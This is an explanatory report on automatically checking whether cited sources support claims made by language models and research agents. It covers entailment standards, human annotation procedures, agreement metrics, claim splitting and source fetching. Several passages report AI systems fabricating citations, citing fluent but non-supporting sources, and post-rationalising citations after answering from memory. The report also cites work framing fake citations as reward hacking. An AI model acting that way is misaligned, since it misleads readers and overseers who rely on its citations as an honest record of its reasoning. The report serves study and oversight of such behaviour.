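# Automated checking of whether cited evidence supports a generated claim

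## What a citation-support check decides

Citation-support checking is deciding whether a cited text supports the statement that cites it. Editors, reviewers and law clerks have long done this by hand. Computer scientists took it up when language models began to write answers with citations, usually by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and the model writes its answer from them. A support checker is any program that takes a claim and its cited evidence and returns a verdict.

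Suppose a system generates the claim: "The trial enrolled 200 patients and cut relapses by a third [1][2]." Source 1 gives the enrolment as 200 patients. Source 2 gives relapse rates of 30% among controls and 20% among treated patients. Neither source contains the words "by a third", but a reader can calculate the reduction from source 2, since the treated patients' rate is 10 percentage points lower and 10 is a third of 30.

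The claim here is the sentence, or any part of it, being checked for support. The cited evidence is the text of the sources its citation markers point to. Evidence supports a claim when a reader who had only that evidence would accept the whole claim. Source 1 does not establish the relapses and source 2 does not establish the enrolment, so neither supports the whole sentence alone. Together they do, provided the reader can tell that both describe the same trial. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) asked human annotators whether a hearer would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Their procedure is called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

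People responsible for what an AI system writes will want a program to check whether its citations support its claims, mainly because there are so many citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted an average of 41 web addresses per query in the output of one deep research agent (a system that searches in many steps and writes a long report) and 113 in that of another. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly contest for search systems, entrants could attach up to 20 passages to each sentence. The organisers could afford to judge only the first passage for each sentence, on 36 topics, and that alone took 10,907 human judgments, according to Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. Bad citations are also hard to spot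 from the prose alone. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes research agents that write fluent text with valid-looking citations to sources that do not support it. An overseer who cannot read every source can use a checker's verdicts to choose which ones to open, if the checker's errors are few enough and of the right kind.

### Entailment, strict and everyday

Many checkers treat the task as natural-language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The older name is recognising textual entailment, and Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, notes that researchers often use the two names interchangeably. In one of the survey's examples, the premise that a woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog entails that she is on the phone,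 contradicts that she is sleeping, and leaves open whether she is walking her dog. In citation checking, the cited evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Source 2 entails "relapses fell by a third", contradicts "relapses doubled" and leaves open "the trial enrolled 200 patients". Source 2 supports neither of the last two claims, but an overseer would treat them differently, because a contradiction suggests that the system misread the source, while an open verdict may mean only that it put the citation marker in the wrong place.

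In formal semantics, one text entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance in which the first is true. Almost nothing in ordinary prose meets that standard. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), which describes the first contest on the task, instead says that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The contest's annotators accepted that a text calling Yemen an Arab republic entails that its national language is Arabic, and that a cardinal killed in a shootout in May 1993 died in 1993, although he could in theory have survived into the next year. Annotators could assume that a company has a chief executive, but not that Yahoo paid 1.63 billion dollars for the firm Overture, which is too specific to count as common knowledge.

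A support checker needs some of this looseness. Under strict logic, even the trial claim would fail, since the treated patients could have relapsed less for some reason other than the treatment. But "most likely true" is too loose a standard and accepts too many claims. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a man who enters a raffle with a million tickets. He has almost certainly lost, but the sentence about his entering does not entail that he lost, and nobody would cite it for that. The paper proposes instead that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself from the text, not just that it is probably true.

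Whether evidence entails or supports a claim then depends a good deal on who the typical reader is. Korman and colleagues make entailment relative to a group of readers, because a chemist can infer from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" that FeSO4·7H2O is green, and most other people cannot. A reader judging support from "that evidence alone" still uses arithmetic and general knowledge, but may not use another source on the same matter. The line between general knowledge and another source is not sharp.

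They also show that adding text can undo an entailment. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, the words "But not really" come right after the statement that the tree was happy. Similarly, if source 2 withdrew its relapse figures a page later, a checker given only the earlier paragraph would pass a claim that a reader of the whole paper would not.

### What support leaves open

A support verdict answers one question, and people often take it to answer others.

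The most basic of these is whether the source exists, since a support checker can't judge a source that doesn't open. Rao and colleagues tested 53,090 addresses that ten models and agents, since superseded, had cited in answer to research queries. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the model. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. Rao and colleagues classify these as hallucinated, meaning that they probably never existed, and call the figures lower bounds. That seems too confident, because a real page that went offline without ever being archived would also be classified as hallucinated. A program can settle most of these cases without interpreting the source's text, and the tool that Rao and colleagues released for this is 83 lines long.

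Topical relevance is easier to mistake for support, partly because of how systems find sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* notes that retrieval picks texts by cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are after a model has turned them into vectors, not whether one supports the other. A review article on relapse in the same disease would score well against the trial claim without supporting any of it. Several recent datasets give this case its own label. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes data from a shared task on checking citations to papers. Of its 2,162 labelled examples, 1,029 are "Supported" and 376 are "Topical Match", where the paper is on the subject but lacks the claimed evidence. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) labels much the same case "Peripheral" and counts it as a major error. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, checks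 separately whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the point beyond sharing its topic.

Models do confuse the two. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a test on legal citations in which the cited page was swapped for another page of the same case. In the basic set-up, GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the swaps. Most of the swapped examples contained a verbatim quotation. In 92% of the quotation examples that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a plain text search would have caught the swap.

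A claim can be supported by its cited source and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are factual and left the quality of the source to other measures. Korman and colleagues note that one may justifiably infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "the moon is made of green cheese" without believing either. In the trial example, suppose that each group had 100 patients, and that 30 relapsed in one and 20 in the other. If the treatment did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. The claim would report its sources accurately even though the treatment might be useless. A true claim can also fail the check because its citation points to the wrong page.

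Last, the system may not have used the source to write the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. They call the second case post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation marker in both cases.

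To look for this, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, pasted each into a different document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one added to the model's sources, and in 57% when it was one the model had rated relevant but left uncited. Both rates cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, counted every case, and added a control run without the planted words. They found rates of 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages and 2.9% on a fourth with web passages. The 57% should therefore not be treated as a general rate for AI citations, but both experiments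 show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation.

A support checker that reads only the claim and the source cannot detect whether the system used the source to produce the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that no test on inputs and outputs can, and that detecting it requires examining the model's internal computation. If a system recalled the trial's results from training and then attached sources 1 and 2, the checker would correctly pass the claim. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to verify the claim, but it would mislead an overseer who treats the citations as a record of how the system reached its conclusions. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* blurs this distinction by using "citation faithfulness" for what this report calls support.

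### Scoring a checker against people

Researchers judge a checker by comparing its verdicts with those of human readers. Here are invented results for 100 claims:

| | Checker passes | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers find support | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Readers find no support | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Precision is the share of claims a checker puts in a class that belong there. Recall is the share of claims belonging in that class that the checker finds. For the class "supported", precision is 76/84, or 0.90, and recall is 76/80, or 0.95. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.93. For the class "unsupported", the same verdicts give a precision of 12/16, or 0.75, a recall of 12/20, or 0.60, and an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, which is 0.80 here.

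The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, 8/20 or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it flags, 4/80 or 5%. The chance that a passed claim is unsupported is a separate figure, 8/84 or a little under one in ten, and it would rise if the system being checked made a larger share of unsupported claims.

Checker and readers agree on 88 of the 100 claims, which flatters the checker, because most claims are supported and two judges who both usually answer "supported" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

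kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, readers find 80% of claims supported, the checker passes 84%, and the two agree on 88%. By chance, they would both choose "supported" in 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2% of cases and "unsupported" in 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2%, for a total of 70.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704), or 0.59. A program that passed every claim would agree with the readers 80% of the time and score an F1 of 0.89 on the supported class, but its kappa would be zero. In the entailment contest that Dagan and colleagues ran, two annotators agreed on about 80% of examples. Their kappa was 0.6, about the same as the invented checker's, because true and false cases were balanced and chance agreement was only 50%.

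Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items they order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a checker ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and differ on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This is run-level agreement, meaning agreement on which systems are better. It can be high even when agreement on single claims is poor, because errors partly cancel in a system's average. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o and human judges working from scratch gave the same verdict on a three-level scale for 56% of sentences. Yet when Thakur and colleagues used the two sets of verdicts to rank the 45 submissions, tau was above 0.79, so, ignoring ties, the rankings ordered roughly nine in ten pairs alike.

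Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class the author counts as positive, and authors differ. *Is this Citation on Point?* counts bad citations as positive, so GPT-5's recall of 55.5% means that it falsely accepted 44.5% of the swapped pages, and its false positive rate of 11.6% is a false rejection rate. In a study that counted supported claims as positive, "false positive rate" would mean the false acceptance rate. Thakur and colleagues use precision and recall differently, to grade the answers. Their precision measures how well the citations support their sentences, and their recall measures how many of the sentences have that support.

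## How human annotators judge support

A checker's score depends on whose judgments it is compared with and on the instructions those people were given. Many studies use at least part of AIS, a procedure in which annotators judge whether "According to P, s" holds for a source P and a statement s. Rashkin and colleagues published the full instructions, which are stricter than that phrase suggests.

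### The AIS procedure

Under AIS, annotators judge a claim by its explicature, a linguist's term for the complete statement that a sentence makes in its context. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". No source can support that sentence on its own, because "he" could be anyone, so annotators judge whether a source supports the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A paragraph with his date of birth and the album's release date does, since AIS lets the reader do the subtraction. The definition also fixes the time at which the reader interprets the claim. A source that dates Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" for a reader in 2021, but not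 in 2010.

Annotators answer two yes-or-no questions. The first, the comprehension question, asks whether they can understand everything in the claim. At this point they see the claim and any earlier conversation, but not the source. A news summary fails if it opens with "the bill" and never identifies the bill. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because people otherwise use it to fill in whatever the claim left out.

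After a "yes" to the previous question, the source appears, and the support question asks whether it fully supports all the information in the claim. Annotators test the claim by putting "according to the document" in front of it. They also ask whether the source's author would accept the claim as an accurate account, a standard taken from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. A single unsupported detail is enough for a "no". If the source gives only 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, the claim that it opened in "late 1904" fails. Annotators must ignore whether the claim answers the user's question. When asked in which era the British invasion in music happened, one system listed the bands that led it. The annotators judged the answer supported because the source listed the same bands.

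Annotators can also flag an item and skip it if, for example, the text is corrupted, the source is too short to show what it is about, or only an expert could follow the source. Because of this last exclusion, the agreement figures for AIS come from sources a lay reader can understand, and they are a poor guide to how well people would agree about a biochemistry paper.

### How well AIS annotators agreed

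Rashkin and colleagues tried the procedure on three tasks: answering questions in a conversation (two datasets), summarising news articles, and describing a table in a sentence. Nine full-time annotators rated the items after pilot rounds in which they had to justify each rating in writing. Five of them judged each item, and the majority decided the verdict. In the table below, pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, but can handle more than two annotators.

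| Task (dataset) | Comprehension: pairwise | Comprehension: alpha | Support: pairwise | Support: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (QReCC) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Tables (ToTTo) | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

The four datasets have similar results on the support question. Results are weaker on whether a news summary makes sense by itself, probably because the summaries follow the style of newspaper highlights, which are written as if the reader already knows the story.

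Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 items from each of two datasets and discussed their answers to reach a joint verdict on each item. On the support question, individual annotators matched this verdict 86% of the time for summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% for QReCC conversations (alpha 0.54). They matched it no better than chance on whether summaries were understandable. The annotators agreed with one another more than with the joint verdicts, which tended to be stricter when the source or the claim was vague. High agreement among annotators can therefore reflect shared leniency.

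The procedure detects large differences. Annotators found support for 87% to 88% of a question-answering model's understandable answers when it had the source, but only 22% to 25% when it did not. Many human-written texts also fail AIS. Only 54% of the understandable reference summaries in the news dataset passed, and 16% of the reference replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, whose writers had often added their own thoughts and experiences.

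Rashkin and colleagues then varied the design on 200 summaries, using untrained annotators. One version dropped the comprehension question, another replaced yes or no with a five-point scale, and a third had annotators rate each sentence separately, which raised the average time per summary from 204 to 258 seconds. Every version ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. But on the 50 summaries that the experts had rated, the majority verdict matched the experts' only 27 times with the original design and 26 to 31 times with the others. This suggests that training matters more than the layout of the form, though the counts may include disputes about comprehension and so aren't strictly comparable with the 86% above.

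### Later versions of the procedure

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, applied AIS to systems that answer a question and cite one Wikipedia paragraph. They counted an answer as "attributable" only if the rater said yes to both AIS questions. Five raters judged each answer to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the majority verdict was used. The best system that searched before answering scored 65.5%, or 71.4% when an entailment model helped to choose the paragraph. A system whose language model named the web page from memory scored 46.0%. The single verdict is convenient, but a "no" doesn't show whether the answer was unclear or the paragraph didn't support it.

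In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) extended the procedure to crowd workers and commercial products. They put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. Thirty-four workers who had passed a qualification test rated the responses, spending about four minutes on each. The workers removed sentences that needed no citation, such as questions to the user, but kept all statements about the world, even obvious ones like "The sky is blue". They then opened the cited pages, judged whether each one supported the statement, and pasted in the sentences that justified their verdict. If a statement had several citations, they also judged whether the pages together supported all of it.

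The audit scored the engines on citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that partly supports a statement counts towards precision only if the citations together support the whole statement and none does so alone. In the trial example from the previous section, sources 1 and 2 would both count, but neither would if a third cited source supported the whole sentence.

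On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The recall figure is a plain average of four very different engines: perplexity.ai had 68.7%, NeevaAI 67.6%, Bing Chat 58.7% and YouChat 11.1%. Without YouChat, whose answers often had no citations, the average would be 65%. Engines with less accurate citations tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness (a correlation of −0.96), though four engines are too few to establish a trend. All these numbers describe products of early 2023, not current ones.

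Later evaluations have kept the audit's three grades. Thakur and colleagues used a version at TREC 2024 in which full support means that the passage supports all the information in the sentence, partial support that it supports only some, and no support that it is irrelevant and supports none of it. A sentence without a citation automatically gets "no support". The assessors made one judgment per sentence and passage, with no separate comprehension question. *Where did you get that?* (2025), on attribution in summaries written for analysts, keeps the three grades and adds "unclear" and "refute".

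Other studies have used different kinds of annotators or given them different things to judge. The three annotators in *Is this Citation on Point?* were legal analysts with litigation experience, who read the full cited document and had instructions not to accept topical relevance alone as support. Only ten citations per dataset went to all three, too few to measure agreement precisely. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators first decided whether the cited segments together supported a fact, then selected the segments that the proof strictly required, so that a system gained nothing by citing everything. They agreed 86.1% of the time. The paper compares this favourably with the 82.2% in Liu and colleagues' audit, but the crowd workers in that audit had a different task, judging whole sentences against web pages.

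### Why careful readers disagree

Judging support is difficult partly because it is unclear how much a reader may add to the source. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these three films are the trilogy and assume that the claim means the cinema versions. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found a football claim that depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same team. A model that treated them as the same team labelled the claim as supported, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might reasonably have rejected it.

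Names caused most of the disagreements between annotators and experts over conversations in the AIS study. In one case, the annotators accepted a source about "mayer" and his charity as support for a claim about John Mayer, but the experts did not. In another, the source referred only to "she" and "veneman", and the five annotators voted three to two that it did not support a claim about Ann Veneman. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that instructions need a rule on whether a surname is enough to identify someone. Such a rule would raise agreement but would not make the evidence clearer.

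Annotators similarly disagree about loose paraphrases. *FECT* (2025) tested claims about customer-service calls. Annotators agreed that a customer who said "That's great news!" was satisfied, although the transcript never used the word. They disagreed about a claim that a customer was frustrated, because some assumed that the concern the customer voiced could have led to frustration. Rounded numbers raise the same problem, such as when the source gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000.

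The instructions cause some of the disagreement. The AIS guidelines give a source that mentions only "the event" as an example of something to flag, yet annotators voted yes or no in the Veneman case, where the source was similarly vague. Since the agreement figures leave out flagged ratings, and annotators flagged up to 8.5% of one system's outputs, some of the hardest cases may be missing from the table above. Contradiction is also poorly defined. At TREC, "no support" describes an irrelevant passage, so a passage that is on the subject and contradicts the claim fits none of the three definitions well. Liu and colleagues treated contradiction as a form of partial or no support in their paper, but gave workers a separate option for a page that both supports and refutes a statement. For cases the definitions don't cover, the guidelines for both AIS and the audit tell annotators to use their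 best judgment.

In every version of the AIS task, annotators said that reading the source document took the longest, and often that it was the hardest part. They can confirm a claim as soon as they find the right sentence, but to reject one they may have to read everything. Over the study, average time fell from 137 to 73 seconds per conversational answer and from 308 to 264 seconds per summary. Annotators may have become more skilled, or they may have been rushing. Audits found 96% to 99% of sampled ratings sound, but a project lead on the annotators' own team carried them out. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of how to trace unsupported claims, reduced the reading by showing annotators only nine or ten articles per claim. Some claims needed evidence from outside that selection, and the study used an author's label for those.

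### How high a checker can score

If people disagree, no program can match all of them. Liu and colleagues had three workers judge each of 250 responses, and on whether a statement's citations together supported it, pairs of workers agreed 82.2% of the time. Treat the verdict as yes or no. The three workers then either agree, in which case all three pairs match, or split two to one, in which case one pair in three matches. If u is the share of statements on which all three agree, then

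u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.822, so u = 0.733.

The panel therefore disagreed on roughly a quarter of the statements. A program that always returned the majority verdict would match a randomly chosen worker in 0.733 + 0.267 × 2/3 = 91.1% of cases. Liu and colleagues report the same figure for how often individuals match the majority, so it provides no information beyond the 82.2%. The 91.1% slightly overstates the ceiling for a checker tested against single annotators, because each worker's own vote counted toward the majority.

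A checker that agrees with single annotators 82% of the time on such data does as well as another annotator would. One that reaches 88% may only be better than people at predicting the typical answer, including the usual leniency about surnames, rather than at judging support. A score well above 91% would be a reason to suspect that test labels had leaked into its training. Majority labels from five trained annotators are more consistent, so a checker can reach higher agreement with them.

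Mistakes in the labels further limit how high a checker can score. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four language models judge each one. Two of the paper's authors then examined the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the human label and three automatic judges approved the model's reasoning. The two at first agreed on only 52.4% of these, as one would expect of cases picked for being difficult. They finally classed 117 examples (6.7% of the whole set) as mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) as ambiguous. Incomplete information in the source caused 38% of the ambiguity, vague wording 30%, missing background knowledge 20% and numerical precision 10%.

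A perfect checker would be marked wrong on all the mislabelled examples and, if the ambiguous labels were random, on half the ambiguous ones, so it would score roughly 89%. The search could not find wrong labels that all four models agreed with, and correcting labels only where models disagreed with them tends to raise the scores of similar models. The corrections changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1, which had scored slightly lower than MiniCheck, finished four macro-F1 points ahead of it.

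The ceiling also differs from claim to claim. *VeriTrail* cites an earlier dataset, AmbiFC, in which alpha was 0.55 for claims that annotators felt sure about and 0.21 for those where they reported uncertainty. People can often tell which claims are doubtful. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), linguists marked summary sentences that were too ambiguous to judge, and kappa was about 0.73 after two experts reviewed the labels. Rashkin and colleagues suggest separating unanimous items from contested ones, which seems clearly better for testing checkers than a single average. With a single average, a checker that errs only over surnames and rounding, and so has reached the limit of what the labels can measure, could get the same 85% as one that still makes clear errors such as passing "late 1904".

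## Preparing the claim and the source text

Before a checker gives a verdict, a program has to choose which words to treat as the claim and which text to treat as the evidence. Mistakes at this stage change verdicts and are hard to spot afterwards, because "unsupported" can mean either that the source lacks the fact or that the checker never received the right part of the source. The example here is a short report about the trial from the first section: "The trial ran in Norway. It enrolled 200 patients [1]. Relapses fell by a third [2]."

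### Sentences and citation scope

Most programs begin by splitting the report into sentences, which can be difficult. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split 396 answers from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot at line breaks before running a standard sentence splitter, because bulleted items often have no full stop and the splitter would have treated a whole list as one sentence. About 8% of the 6,490 sentences this produced were unusable, such as lead-ins, questions and entries from the reference list. Annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in the final sample. Some sentences can't be classified without their neighbours. For example, "Investing in renewable energy sources" is advice if the list is introduced as steps that businesses should take, but a checkable fact if it is introduced as what one company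 did.

Tables have no sentences. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) left them out of its tests of research agents, so its results don't cover numbers in table cells, which may be the ones a reader most wants checked.

The program must also decide on citation scope, the text that a marker covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a parser that finds the markers in a report from its formatting, without using a language model, and splits a range such as [1-3] into three separate citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to that sentence and to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage. A narrower rule would apply a marker only to the sentence containing it.

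Suppose source 1 gives the enrolment but not the country. Under the backward rule, marker [1] covers the first two sentences. The checker flags the first sentence, which mentions Norway, and passes the other two, so 67% of the citation checks succeed. Under the narrow rule, the checker counts the first sentence as uncited and tests only the other two. Both pass, so the score is 100%.

Models often put one citation at the end of several related sentences. The backward rule fits this pattern, whereas the narrow rule would make most of those sentences look uncited. But the backward rule also attributes to source 1 a sentence that the model may have added from memory. Hirsch and colleagues instead have a language model decide from the meaning which citations belong to which sentence. This is closer to what a human reader does, but adds another step that can go wrong. A study that reports its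 results under both rules would show how much its score depends on this choice.

### Splitting sentences into facts

The sentence "The trial enrolled 200 patients and cut relapses by a third" contains at least two facts, and a single verdict does not show which one lacks support. Many programs therefore split sentences into smaller claims and check each one. A well-known early example is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It breaks a long text into "atomic" facts and reports the share that a reference source supports. According to Rao and colleagues, this share fell from 80% for frequently mentioned entities to 16% for rare ones.

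It is unclear how finely a claim should be split. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This can be split into one claim for each state, but those can be split further, into "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and eventually "California exists". They cite three earlier studies as evidence that splitting claims into smaller facts does not consistently improve fact-checking.

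This may be because splitting a sentence gives the checker more chances to flag it wrongly. The hypothetical checker in the first section flagged 5% of supported claims and passed 40% of unsupported ones. Suppose it has the same error rates on small facts, its errors are independent, and a sentence fails if any of its facts fails. For a fully supported sentence with four facts, the chance of a false flag rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If one of the four facts is unsupported, the chance that the whole sentence passes falls only from 40% to 0.40 × 0.95³, or 34%. So splitting helps only if small facts are easier to judge than whole sentences. They probably are when a sentence lists unrelated facts, as in the trial example.

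Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can lose the connection between them, even when that connection is the sentence's main point. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that Google's policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on projects led to the creation of Gmail. The model that split the sentence dropped that link, so a checker could confirm every piece without testing whether the policy led to Gmail. Similarly, a source might support "patients received the treatment" and "relapses fell by a third" without supporting "the treatment cut relapses by a third".

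Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify. The table shows the average number of claims per sentence, the share of claims that follow from the report, and the share of the checkable content that the claims capture. All four methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also graded the results. The researchers spot-checked the grades.

| Method | Claims per sentence | Claims that follow from the report | Checkable content captured |
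|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2.85 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 3.31 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 3.78 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 4.64 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

About one in nine claims extracted by DnD, which splits text the most finely, does not follow from the text it came from. If a checker flags one of those claims, the error may be in the extraction and not in the report. VeriScore makes few such errors, but it misses 44% of the checkable content, which then goes unchecked.

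### Context for the claim and for the evidence

Extracted claims often make no sense on their own. For example, "It enrolled 200 patients" needs the name of the trial. Rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text is called decontextualisation. AIS annotators work out in their heads what "he" refers to, but a program has to write it down.

It is hard to tell from a claim alone how much context to add. Metropolitansky and Larson give the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a checker might reject it after finding that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, which doesn't contradict the original sentence. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount looks incomplete, but only one court fits the description.

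The researchers therefore measure whether missing context changes the verdict. For each claim, a language model writes a version with as much context as possible. The program then searches the web separately for both versions and judges each against what it finds. Across the four extraction methods and two search set-ups, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. The figure is probably lower in citation checking, where the citation determines the evidence, so extra context cannot lead the search to different pages. Adding context can also introduce errors. In 3 of 80 rewritten claims that the researchers reviewed, the model had added details from its own knowledge, such as that fossil-fuel vehicles have internal combustion engines. A cited source that doesn't mention the engines would then fail to support the rewritten claim, even if it supports the original.

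The evidence needs context as much as the claim does. Metropolitansky and Larson first used an NLI model to test whether extracted claims followed from their original sentences, with the sentence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. One sentence read "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The claim was correct, because the previous sentence named Plankalkül. But the model's input did not include that previous sentence, and it returned "neutral", which a checker would report as unsupported. Rewriting the claim could not have fixed this, since the unresolved pronoun was in the premise. The same error can occur whenever a program compares a claim with a single sentence from a cited page.

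The researchers labelled 80 claims by hand, and the NLI model's labels differed from theirs on 32. Adding the user's question and the surrounding text to the premise reduced this to 12, but the longer premise often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the program had to cut some of it off. GPT-4o's labels, produced with the same context in the prompt, differed on five. The sample is small, and GPT-4o's better result may be partly due to its being a stronger model as well as to its longer input.

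### Fetching the source

When the claim is ready, the program follows the marker to its source, usually a web address. The rates of dead and probably fabricated links that Rao and colleagues found, given in the first section, differ by type of system. In the two deep research agents they tested, 10.7% of links had no trace in the web archive, against 4.8% in eight models that answered after one round of search. The pooled figure for agents is misleading because 73% of their links came from one Google system, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average for the simpler models. It had more links to pages that had existed but gone offline (6.6%), which suggests that it had retrieved them from an outdated search index.

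Fabricated links are a fairly tractable problem. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links that didn't open fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model told to remove broken links could cite a working page on the same topic that doesn't support the claim.

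Pages that exist but block automated requests are a bigger problem for a support checker. In a second test of 168,021 links from three models, 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links returned code 403, which means the website refused the request. Rao and colleagues didn't count these as dead. They later opened a sample of doubtful links in a real browser, including 383 that had returned this code. About 16% of these displayed the page, 84% stayed behind a paywall or a test for robots, and one was dead. Most of the refusals came from academic publishers, so a checker is more likely to be blocked from a chemistry paper than a court ruling. If a checker scores every refused page as "unsupported", a system with 17% of its links refused could score at most 83%, however good its citations were.

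In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not tell a work that did not exist from one that its databases did not cover. The study then used a language model with web search to recheck the 31,980 citations that the verifier had called fabricated or unverifiable, but accepted its "real" labels without rechecking them. This had worked on earlier data but failed on the new citations, so rechecking only the failures is not always enough. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) puts technical failures, such as a malformed reply from the judge, in a separate category and never counts them as "not enough information". Pages that refuse access should be handled the same way.

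The fetched text must also preserve whatever the citation refers to, such as page numbers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests checkers on legal documents, counts a correct quotation as a false citation if it is on a different page from the one cited. The checker can apply this rule only if the text still has its page numbers. If a court opinion has none, the checker judges only the quoted words. Many programs that convert web pages or PDFs to plain text discard page numbers, so a checker that uses their output cannot catch this error.

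### How much of the source the checker reads

A fetched page may be far longer than the checker can read, or than its developers want to pay for. The simplest solution is to keep only the beginning. Another is to divide the page into chunks and pass on those that look most relevant. A third is to have a model select evidence sentences first, as Hirsch and colleagues do. Their program prompts a language model for every passage that bears on the claim, confirms that the passages appear word for word in the source, and then checks whether together they support the claim. If they don't, the model selects again. If the model finds no passage, the program records a hallucination, so a supported claim can be wrongly flagged when the model overlooks the evidence.

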